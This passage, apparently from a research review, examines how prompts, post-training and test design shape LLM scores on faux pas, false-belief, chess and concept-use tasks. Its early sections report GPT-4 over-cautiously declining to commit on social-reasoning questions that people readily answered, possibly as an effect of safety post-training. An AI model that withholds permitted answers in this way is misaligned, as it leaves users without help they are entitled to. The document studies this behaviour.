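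A reviewer asked for a broader comparison, including models with and without RLHF. Strachan and colleagues responded by adding LLaMA2-Chat in three sizes, but all three had also been through post-training. LLaMA2-70B never expressed uncertainty in the three-version test, so post-training does not always make a model cautious about such questions. GPT-3.5 never expressed uncertainty in that test either, even though it had failed the original question more often than GPT-4, so GPT-3.5's caution, at least, depended heavily on the wording.

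The same reviewer pointed out that understanding a hint also requires going beyond what someone literally said, which GPT-4 did very well. Strachan and colleagues answered that the hinting test invites speculation, whereas the faux pas test requires the model to commit to a conclusion. That seems right, but it means GPT-4's caution is a response to one kind of question, so a general reluctance to go beyond the evidence would not explain it.

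A better test would be to ask GPT-4 the original question before and after post-training and compare the probabilities of "no", "yes" and "it is unclear". If the base version favoured "no" and the chat version favoured "it is unclear", post-training would be the likely cause. Separating the effect of the measures against hallucination from that of the rest of post-training would still take further work.

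*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) examined the effects of post-training in open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Post-training improved general comprehension but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind tasks. This fits the idea that post-training can make models too cautious to answer, although the lower accuracy could have other causes. When a model's safety training might lead it to refuse a question, Aoshima and Akiyama recommend asking it which interpretation is more plausible.

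### Was "it is unclear" a wrong answer?

Another reviewer agreed with GPT-4 about a story in which Uncle Tom may or may not have known that a pie was an apple pie. The reviewer knew someone to whom almost the same thing had happened, and doubted that a good test should penalise a non-committal answer. Strachan and colleagues found that only 78% of people had given the expected answer to that story, and replaced it with the curtains story as the paper's example. The change made the paper clearer but did not answer the reviewer's objection.

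The story doesn't say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, so the question "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" has no definite answer if taken literally. People take it as a request for the most sensible conclusion, and almost none of them gave a non-committal answer. GPT-4 may have understood this and withheld its conclusion, or it may have misread the instruction and thought the question was about what the story establishes. The likelihood wording would fix either problem, so the experiment doesn't show which one occurred.

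A sizeable minority of the human participants also misread a question. When asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, they answered "no" because the speaker hadn't known any better. The test's original rules require correct answers to all four questions, so these people would have failed those stories. Partly for this reason, Strachan and colleagues based their main scores on the last question alone. Under the original rules, human scores were lower but still above GPT-4's.

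The three-version test shows more clearly when GPT-4 was too cautious. After neutral remarks, it declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 human responses. The researchers wrote these remarks to give no hint either way, so declining was arguably the better answer. But GPT-4 also declined in 17 of 90 responses when the remark implied knowledge, and none of the 298 human responses did. If Amanda asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, there is little reason to doubt that she remembers him.

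A model can also give a non-committal answer because it failed to work something out. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes GPT-4 declining to answer questions about what one character believes about another's belief. The paper attributes this to the complexity of the question, which led GPT-4 to treat the necessary information as missing. Trying other prompts made no significant difference. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from the faux pas result that a model that says "not enough information" always knows the answer but hasn't given it.

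### Later tests

Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, carried out a partial replication, but they also used GPT-4 (the November 2023 version). In pilot runs, the model tended to offer several possible answers, so they told it to give only the most likely one, be brief and put itself in the characters' shoes. It scored 92% on an adult version of the faux pas test, in both English and German, compared with 95% for people in an earlier study. They report that GPT-4 scored about 60% in Strachan and colleagues' experiment.

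The instruction to choose one answer probably helped, but Holl-Etten and colleagues did not run the test without it. They also used different stories, scored six questions per story and did not mark an answer wrong for expressing uncertainty. GPT-4 still used words such as "maybe" in 42% of its German answers, so it could choose an answer as instructed and still hedge.

Reasoning models have since made gains on theory-of-mind tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes these gains to models finding the right answer more reliably, and argues that the models probably don't reason about minds in a fundamentally new way.

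Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that such benchmarks in general do not test whether a model has a causal model of mental states. This objection also applies to the faux pas experiments. GPT-4's answers changed sensibly with the speaker's remark, but it might have learned only which remarks usually go with ignorance.

*Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly eight later models committed to explanations of 604 social episodes, each written to have no definite explanation. When first asked for plausible explanations, the models gave highly certain answers in fewer than 5% of cases. Their answers became more certain after further questions, the last of which asked for a clearer answer, although the questions added no information about the episode. These answers were also more certain than those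 the models gave when asked for a clearer answer at the start. An evaluator who keeps pressing a model may therefore get a firm answer even when the evidence does not support one.

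## False beliefs: base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models

GPT-4's caution about social blunders may have come from its post-training, but Strachan and colleagues could not check this because they tested only chat versions. Developers of open-weight models often publish both base and chat versions. In 2026, several groups compared the two on the false-belief test, the best-known test of theory of mind.

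### The story and its control

In a typical story, David and Marta bring home some wine, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out buying snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. When David comes back for the wine, he will look in the garage, because he doesn't know that Marta moved it.

A model could get this right by always naming the place where David left the wine, so the test needs a control. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, and the right answer is the fridge. A model has to pass both versions to show that it uses what David knows.

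Strachan and colleagues used true-belief stories as a control. In these stories, the second character moves a different object, so the original place is still the right answer. A model that names the last place mentioned would fail these stories, but a model that always names the original place would pass both the true-belief and false-belief versions. The near-perfect scores in that experiment are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

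*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) and *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) both used the stronger control. Their 192 stories, 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, came from a 2023 experiment. The versions vary what David sees, the order in which the story mentions the places, and whether the last line is "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". A model passes an item if it gives the right place a higher probability than the wrong one.

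### What the comparison holds fixed

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture, parameter count and pretraining. If only the tuned version passes a test, post-training made the difference. It might have taught the model the concept, or it might have taught the model to handle the question or ignore a misleading cue.

Post-training also varies between developers. The Llama 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, K2-V2 through fine-tuning alone, and OLMo 2 through both stages plus reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Any of these stages could include stories about mistaken beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found no copies of the test stories. That rules out memorised answers for those models, but they could still have been trained on similar stories.

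The prompt is harder to hold fixed. A base model continues plain text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained to respond to requests inside a template that marks whose turn it is. Giving both an unfinished story keeps the words the same but may put the tuned model at a disadvantage, as a question in the chat template may for the base model. If each gets the format that suits it, a difference in their scores could come from the prompts. The best an evaluator can do is try more than one format and see how much the scores change.

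Trott and colleagues did this for the tuned models. They first gave unfinished stories to 41 models from five families. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, the base OLMo 2 13B and tuned versions of it, reached 74.5%. People had scored about 82.7%. Fourteen of the 41 models shifted their probabilities significantly in the right direction when David had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but instruction tuning made no significant difference.

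They then put the stories into each tuned model's own template, turned the last line into a question and supplied the start of the answer, "David thinks the wine is in the". The average score for these 21 models rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best score did not rise. The shared prompt had put the tuned models at a slight disadvantage, but this explains only a small part of the gap between their scores and people's. Both formats measured only the next word, so neither shows what the models would have answered after working through the story.

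### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models with up to 70 billion parameters, in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. They estimated that instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4 and reasoning training by about 2.1. But the results depended heavily on the kind of story and on the last line. These are the scores of the four OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining:

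| Story and last line | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

For the three larger models, "thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. An evaluator who used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would score the 13B model at 94% and conclude that it understood false beliefs. But the model also named the original place in 81% of the true-belief stories, where that answer was wrong. It named the original place only 13 percentage points more often when David hadn't seen the move than when he had.

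When the last line was "goes to get", the 13B model named the original place 54% of the time in false-belief stories and 10% in true-belief ones, a difference of 44 points. The wording with the lower false-belief score gives better evidence that the model used what David knew.

The bias plausibly comes from ordinary English usage. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doubts the claim or knows it is false, since otherwise "knows" would fit better. A model could learn from this to expect a mistaken belief after "thinks". Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, at about the middle of the range for their models. In some models, the bias is strong enough to hide most of their sensitivity to what David saw.

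Instruction tuning reduced the problem by improving answers to false-belief stories that didn't contain the word "thinks". Reasoning training made those answers worse and also lowered accuracy on true beliefs. The scoring didn't let the reasoning models write out their reasoning, so this result applies only to their first guesses. Only two of the model families included reasoning versions, and the estimates are imprecise.

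### Steering the model's activations

To test whether "thinks" causes the bias, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct directly, a method called activation steering. At each layer, a network represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of stories ending in "thinks" and of the matching stories ending in "goes to get", and subtracted one from the other. They called the difference the think vector. They then added it to the activations for a new story, or subtracted it:

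$$h'=h+\lambda v,\qquad \lambda=1\ \text{or}\ -1$$

Here h is the original activation, v is the think vector and h′ is the activation the network uses from that point on. They built the vector for each scenario from the other 11, so it could not contain details of the scenario being tested.

Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12. In stories without "thinks", adding the vector raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs, just as the word itself does. Subtracting it had the opposite effects, whether or not the story had the word. Adding the vector to false-belief stories that already had "thinks" lowered accuracy, which was the only result in the wrong direction.

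A push towards or away from the original place would help one kind of story and hurt the other, then do the reverse when the sign changes. General damage to the network would be unlikely to do this. The experiment is less convincing about the meaning of "think", because the two last lines also differ in other ways, with one describing where the wine is and the other describing David fetching it. A vector made from "David thinks" and "David knows" would better isolate the meaning of "think".

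Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used a related method with tighter controls. Their prompts stated a belief and a fact, for example that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red. They found a small component of the activations that selects Anna's belief when the prompt asks for it. Removing this component from the base version of OLMo 2 7B cut its correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. The base model needed a few worked examples to answer reliably, but it already had a mechanism for separating belief from reality.

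### When sensitivity to belief appears

The developers of OLMo 2 also published checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7B model scored above 80% on BLiMP, the grammar test, within 25 billion tokens of training, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the false-belief stories.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compares OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models trained on far less text. Pythia 12B still performed at about chance after training on 299 billion tokens, and so did OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so late in pretraining. This suggests that a model must be both large and trained on a great deal of text to improve, although the two families were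 also trained on different text.

Late in the 13B model's pretraining, its accuracy jumped on false-belief stories without "thinks" and dropped on true-belief stories with the word. The model had started naming the original place more often in both, so a general shift towards that answer could explain both changes. A rising false-belief score therefore does not by itself show when a model becomes sensitive to belief. The 44-point difference at the end of pretraining, before any instruction tuning, is better evidence.

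Post-training then improved the 13B model's answers to false-belief stories without the word "thinks", but lowered the 32B model's accuracy on true beliefs. So for OLMo 2, post-training seems to have changed how the models used a sensitivity they already had.

### A scaffold for beliefs about beliefs

The largest gap between a base model and its tuned version comes from a harder task, which tests second-order beliefs, or beliefs about someone else's belief. Steele and colleagues wrote prompts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, and asked for the next word after "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer is "blue".

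The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.09 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.94. Choosing between the two colours at random would score 0.50, so the base model was consistently giving the cup's real colour rather than guessing. Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, and worked examples hardly helped, with scores of 0.11 at 7B and 0.37 at 14B. Examples show a model what form the answer should take, so an unfamiliar format was probably not the main cause of the failures.

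Steele and colleagues then added a scaffold, text that walks the model through the nested belief. Both base models scored 1.00. With a shorter scaffold, which set out only the two steps (Ben's belief, then Anna's view of it) and gave no rule for choosing an answer, they scored 0.99 and 1.00. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models had the ability and that the plain prompt had failed to elicit it.

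The scaffold may contribute more to the correct answers than this interpretation allows. In these prompts, Anna is always right about what Ben believes, so once the scaffold has directed the model to Ben's belief, the model only has to repeat the colour. The tuned model could also have scored 0.94 without second-order reasoning, since a model that ignored "Anna thinks" and completed "Ben thinks the cup is" would also answer "blue". Instruction tuning may have only switched the model from reporting reality to reporting Ben's belief.

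A better item would make the two beliefs differ. Suppose Anna repaints a blue cup red while Ben secretly watches. Ben thinks the cup is red, but Anna thinks he still believes it is blue. A model that stops at Ben's belief would get the answer wrong, with or without the scaffold. Steele and colleagues used deception stories that separate the two beliefs in the 14B base model, and found that different internal components select each one. That supports their reading, but it comes from one model with worked examples in the prompt.

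Worked examples can also create a false success. Given four of them, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87 on a task about which of two painters an observer had seen, regardless of which painter the text mentioned first. But on the task that set belief against reality, examples in the same style led it to answer according to the order of the sentences. Steele and colleagues could tell the two results apart because they had randomised the order and scored each order separately.

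### Changes that should not matter

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski had used to argue that GPT-3.5 might have a theory of mind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she believes it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

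GPT-3.5 also failed when Ullman asked about the character who had moved the object. That story was confusing because it described both characters as unaware of what had happened while they were away. Rivière and colleagues tested a less confusing version, changing only the name in the last line. OLMo 2 13B tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although Marta had put it in the fridge. The model could usually identify who had moved the object, so the error was not simply a failure to track events.

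Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications and fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument works when the failed item tests the same ability as the others, but small changes to a story can require other abilities. Their effect can also depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt for the transparent bag asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" there too, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt.

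Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which GPT-4 went wrong on transparent containers. They added one piece of information at a time to stories in which Anna finds a container of ice cream with "jam" on the label:

| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the container is transparent) | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 20% |
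| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The version about the label is nearly identical to the most successful one, so the extra length cannot explain the improvement. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. As with the scaffold, the added text supplies a step that the test was arguably meant to measure, since working out what people know from what they see is part of theory of mind. The experiment shows where GPT-4 failed and that it could use Anna's knowledge once the story stated it, but not that it could have worked out that knowledge for itself.

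Ullman later accepted part of the criticism. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) acknowledge that items designed to trip up a model may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. They also trace much of the dispute to two different questions: whether models give the same answers as people, and whether they compute those answers in the same way. Passing the standard stories helps answer the first question, while Ullman changed the stories to address the second.

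Ullman had assumed that the changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave such variants to 757 people, who failed half of them. The GPT models also did poorly. People and models may have answered as if the story were the familiar version, or they may have overlooked a physical fact, such as the container being transparent. The experiment could not separate these explanations. People and models may also have failed for different reasons, so the human errors are not a reason to dismiss the models' errors. But a model's failure on one of these variants is evidence of a missing concept only if people who have the concept pass it.

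## Chess: completion models and chat models

In chess, rewording the prompt could cut one chat model's illegal moves from about 25% to 5%, and a completion model from the same company made almost none. By contrast, Trott and colleagues found that a more suitable prompt format hardly changed how well instruction-tuned models did on false-belief stories.

### From illegal moves to 1800 Elo

Chess players write games down in algebraic notation, where e4 means a pawn moves to the square e4 and Nf3 means a knight moves to f3. The record lists only the moves, so a language model has to work out where the pieces stand. In 2023, chat models often got this wrong. They moved rooks through their own pawns or captured their own pieces, and many people concluded that the models did not know the rules. The programmer Grant Slatton (2023) gave GPT-4 long instructions, descriptions of the board and room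 to reason. It still lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead, and Slatton reported that GPT-4 "cannot play chess".

In September 2023, Slatton partly retracted this. OpenAI had released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of replying to a message. When Slatton gave it the record of an unfinished game, it beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated about 1700 and lost respectably at one rated about 2000. Slatton put its strength at about 1800 Elo. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. Slatton also reported another programmer's results from 180 games, in which 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

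Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used a similar prompt, with a header presenting the game as one between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. The table compares it with a typical request to a chat model, using the same position for both:

| | Record to continue | Request in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening text | The players' names, their ratings and the result | An instruction to act as a chess tutor and suggest a move without commentary |
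| Game so far | `1. e4 e5 2.` | `1. e4 e5`, as a message from the user |
| Task for the model | Continue the text | Work out what the user wants and reply with a move |
| A good answer | `Nf3` | `Nf3` |

The first prompt requires no instruction following. The next few characters in a record of a game between strong players are nearly always a legal move and usually a decent one, so the model only has to predict the text.

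But predicting a game is different from trying to win it. Carlini gave the model a game that began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model replied with the same terrible move, probably because people who meet the Bongcloud online often do. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, this was hardly an attempt to play well, so the move is poor evidence of how well the model could play.

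Carlini also tested the model on puzzles taken from real games. For each puzzle, a program constructed a different series of legal but absurd moves that led to the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when it saw the absurd moves instead of the real ones. It may have predicted weak moves because the players now seemed weak, or it may have lost track of the board. Counting illegal moves separately would help distinguish these explanations, because a model imitating a weak player should still play legally, but Carlini counted both illegal moves and bad moves as failures.

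### Thirteen models and four explanations

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) called that result a surprise, since a language model "has no concept of board state". When an OpenAI model failed to produce a legal move in ten attempts, Dynomight played a random legal one for it, so illegal moves did not disqualify these models.

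Dynomight suggested four explanations:

1. Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
3. Some versions of the transformer, the type of network behind these models, are better suited to chess.
4. Different types of training data compete, so a model may need a large enough share of chess.

The first explanation is doubtful because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also instruction-tuned. Dynomight also found a much smaller gap between base and chat models from other companies. However, a commenter on *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum post about the experiment, pointed out that the base models had received a prompt written as an instruction. That put them at a disadvantage, so the comparison may have understated the gap.

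Dynomight found that the open models played much worse if the prompt ended with a space after the move number. Carlini had explained that this can happen because the tokens for words usually include the space before them, so the usual next token doesn't fit after a prompt that already ends in a space.

The follow-up experiment, on GPT-4o, gives better evidence about the chat models. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, mainly by changing the prompt in two ways. Dynomight included three examples of a game with a suitable next move, which gave a huge improvement, and had the model repeat the whole game before adding its own move. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

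Three examples cannot teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability, even after post-training. The examples could have helped by showing what kind of answer to give, or by making the prompt look more like a collection of game records.

There are also two plausible explanations for why repeating the game helps. Once GPT-4o has copied out the moves, its next move continues a game record, much as it would for a completion model. Copying also gives the model more computation before it has to choose a move, which could help it reconstruct the position. An evaluator could separate these explanations by prefilling the copied record, so that the model only has to add the next move. If the model played as well as when it wrote the copy itself, the writing would not explain the improvement.

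### Fine-tuning on two formats

*Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a forum post from a research programme held in the winter of 2023–24, tested whether a little fine-tuning could bring out an ability that a prompt had failed to bring out. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model then behind ChatGPT. The experimenters took a random position from each of about 6,800 chess games and asked for the next move. Some prompts gave the whole game in a single message, while others gave each move as a separate message, with the user and the model taking turns.

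Before fine-tuning, among the prompts that almost always produced something resembling a chess move, the worst led to an illegal move slightly more than 25% of the time and the best about 5%. The completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

The effects of prompt changes were hard to predict. Ending the user's message with a reminder to give only a move greatly improved the results. Adding examples of the output format made them much worse, the opposite of what Dynomight found with GPT-4o. However, these examples were isolated moves with no games attached, and one of them, "aRxd3#", was incorrect notation (it should be "Raxd3#"). Examples can differ greatly, so the failure of one kind is little evidence about whether another would help.

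The experimenters then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt. The copies trained on whole games in one message became very similar and often chose the same moves. The copies trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. They also agreed with the whole-game copies less often than the original model did when given whole games. Fine-tuning on separate messages apparently failed to bring out the same way of playing.

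An evaluator who had fine-tuned the model only on separate messages would therefore have underestimated it. More fine-tuning examples might have closed the gap, but a disappointing score after fine-tuning does not set an upper limit on what a model can do with the same information in another form.

None of the fine-tuned copies made legal moves as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The experimenters suggest that either the chat format or the chat training was holding the model back. But when they compared the quality of legal moves, they could not confidently distinguish the best chat prompts from the completion model. That comparison may have hidden a real difference, because it excluded every position in which any model had made an illegal move, and those positions were probably harder.

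### Strong games in the training data

OpenAI's models may also play better because they have seen more good chess. Willison noted in 2024 that no other company's models had shown any talent for the game, and quoted a December 2023 OpenAI paper that likely explains why. According to the paper, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual format for game records, and these were limited to games between players rated at least 1800.

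This would explain why a bare game record works so well as a prompt, and why models from other companies did badly. The cut-off of 1800 Elo was the minimum rating in the data, so the average player was stronger, and the cut-off may not explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is also estimated at 1800.

The training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the paper was describing GPT-4, which had trained on the strong games and still lost badly when Slatton prompted it as a chat model. Nor can the training data explain why GPT-4o improved when only the prompt changed. The most plausible explanation is that training on many games gave OpenAI's models the ability to play well, but the chat format often failed to bring it out.

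Slatton came to a similar view after seeing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play, and blamed RLHF for the chat models' failures. Slatton also came to believe an earlier claim by Boris Power of OpenAI that GPT-4 played at about 1800 Elo. Results from GPT-4 before its chat training would be good evidence about the effect of RLHF, but Power's claim came without published games.

Comparing OpenAI's products cannot show how much of the difference comes from post-training. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differ in size, pretraining data, post-training and prompt format, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to correct for these differences. OpenAI might also have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct specifically on chess. One observer suspected this because someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier.

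Comparing a base model with its own chat version would be better, for the reasons given in the section on false beliefs, as long as researchers tested each model in both formats. But the open models in Dynomight's experiment played so badly that they had little chess ability for post-training to hide. Researchers could first train an open base model on many strong games, check that it plays well, and then turn it into a chat model.

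### What small chess models add

Adam Karvonen trained a small language model to predict the next character in PGN records, without giving it the rules. Yusuf recounts in *Checking out models* that it learned to play at about 1300 Elo, and that linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. So next-token prediction can produce an internal representation of the board.

Probes of that representation were right about 99.2% of squares. Since a board has 64 squares, they made about one error for every two positions. The errors may come from the probes themselves. If they reflect the model, it could play mostly legal chess and still go wrong whenever a piece it had misplaced mattered.

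Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained larger transformers, with up to 270 million parameters, on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the legal moves. The largest learned to predict the value of moves in unfamiliar positions quite accurately. This is evidence that transformers can learn chess, although Stockfish's scores are a far more direct training signal than the game records a language model learns from.

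Neither result shows that a general chat model has a reliable representation of the board. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, also warns against inferring too much from good moves. Tang's 25-million-parameter model, KinGPT, was trained on pairs of a position and its best move. It outperformed language models more than a hundred times its size on chess puzzles. Tang attributes this to pattern matching.

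One version of KinGPT, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, made legal moves in 98.5% of the test positions. Another, trained on only 54,681 positions from games between chess programs, made legal moves in 28.3%. Tang concludes that the kind of position used in training matters a great deal, but the second version may have done worse because it had too little data.

An informal test in 2023 also suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess skill depended on familiar positions. In Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, the model suggested an illegal move on its second turn. This test has the same weakness as the shuffled alphabets in the letter-string dispute, because the model also had to interpret an unusual description of the starting position.

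### Illegal moves in 2026

Reasoning models have become much better at chess puzzles. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 84% on puzzles involving advanced pawns and 100% on back-rank mates, while GPT-5 Chat, which answers without long reasoning, scored 28% and 68%. *LLM Chess* (2025) also found a clear gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models in full games, although many leading models struggled to finish games or consistently beat a weak opponent. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose moves at random.

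Evaluators now take more care over the format. *Game Arena* (2026) gives models both the moves so far and the current position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that records where every piece stands. A model given FEN should not have to reconstruct the board from the moves, but some earlier models had trouble reading FEN and did better with the list of moves. Epoch AI revised its chess puzzle benchmark after an outside audit in October 2026. The new version prompts a model to continue if it stops before giving a move, and provides a tool for submitting the answer.

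Illegal moves have not disappeared. *ChessBench* (2026) measures them with a coherence score, which multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without any illegal move. Neither share can exceed 1, so a score of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move. These were the five highest scores in July 2026:

| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Elo on ChessBench |
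|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 19.0% | 1149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | Outside the top five |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | Outside the top five |

The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) treats these figures as proof that language models do not keep track of the board. Claude wrote out the argument at the blogger's request, after first disputing the claim. It argues that people who have learned the rules blunder but virtually never move a bishop through a pawn, while language models still do, despite having seen more games than anyone could study in a lifetime. And when a version of Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%, which suggests that it knew how to choose a move but could not work out which ones the position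 allowed.

The rise to 73% is weaker support than it seems, because a model with the list can play legally by copying any entry, without knowing where any piece is. Claude Opus still failed 27% of the time with the list. Losing track of the board cannot explain those failures, but misreading the request or breaking the answer format could. The same problems may also have caused some of the failures without the list.

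With the list, the model also no longer needs to know the position or apply the rules to it. According to Claude's text, the result cannot show which of these the model had trouble with. Giving the model a clear diagram of the current board, without the legal moves, would help separate them. If the illegal moves stopped, the model had probably been losing track of the position. If they continued, asking the model what stands on particular squares would help check whether it could read the diagram.

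The blogger's claim that illegal moves are the main reason for the models' weak play is also doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Elo rating on ChessBench but a much lower coherence score than GPT-5.4, which ranked fourth.

Even a small error rate per move adds up over a game. If games last about 40 moves, GPT-5.4's score corresponds to roughly one illegal move in 500. A model with no usable information about the board would be very unlikely to do so well. In the 180 games that Slatton relayed, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800 Elo, yet 0.3% of 8,000 moves were illegal. That is 24 illegal moves, so up to 13% of those games may have contained at least one. These rates are good evidence that the models track the board less reliably than a person looking at one, but they fit an error-prone representation of the board better than no representation at all.

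## Definitions: concepts a model can explain but not use

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line, which had to rhyme with "out" at the end of the first. GPT-4o filled in "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

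Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and argue that no person would give this combination of answers. In the earlier disputes, a model failed a test and researchers looked for an ability that the test might have missed. GPT-4o passed one test of a concept and failed another, so an evaluator has to decide which result to believe.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

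A teacher can't check a student's judgment of every possible haiku and instead asks a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every example, and asking them for a definition will reveal it.

They put the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every text that isn't. There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F_h,

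$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

and no smaller part of S would do. A person who gets the keystone questions right therefore has the correct interpretation of everything else too.

Suppose everyone believes either that haikus go 5-7-5 or that they go 5-8-5. A single 5-7-5 poem about a frog is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation will accept it. But a model might accept 5-7-5 poems unless they mention snow. It would accept the frog poem and still be wrong about haikus. Exams written for people are valid tests of models if models can misunderstand only in the ways people do, but Mancoridis and colleagues think models can misunderstand in other ways.

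The logic is sound, but it leaves open which questions are keystones. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly used definitions as keystones. The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding much. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but can't use it has a failing that is fairly common among students.

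Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and simulated a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and up to four correct judgments about examples. They then measured how often a model that had passed would judge all of ten more examples correctly. The average was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four extra judgments. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, and even a model with an independent 91% chance of judging each example correctly would score only about 0.40.

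### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

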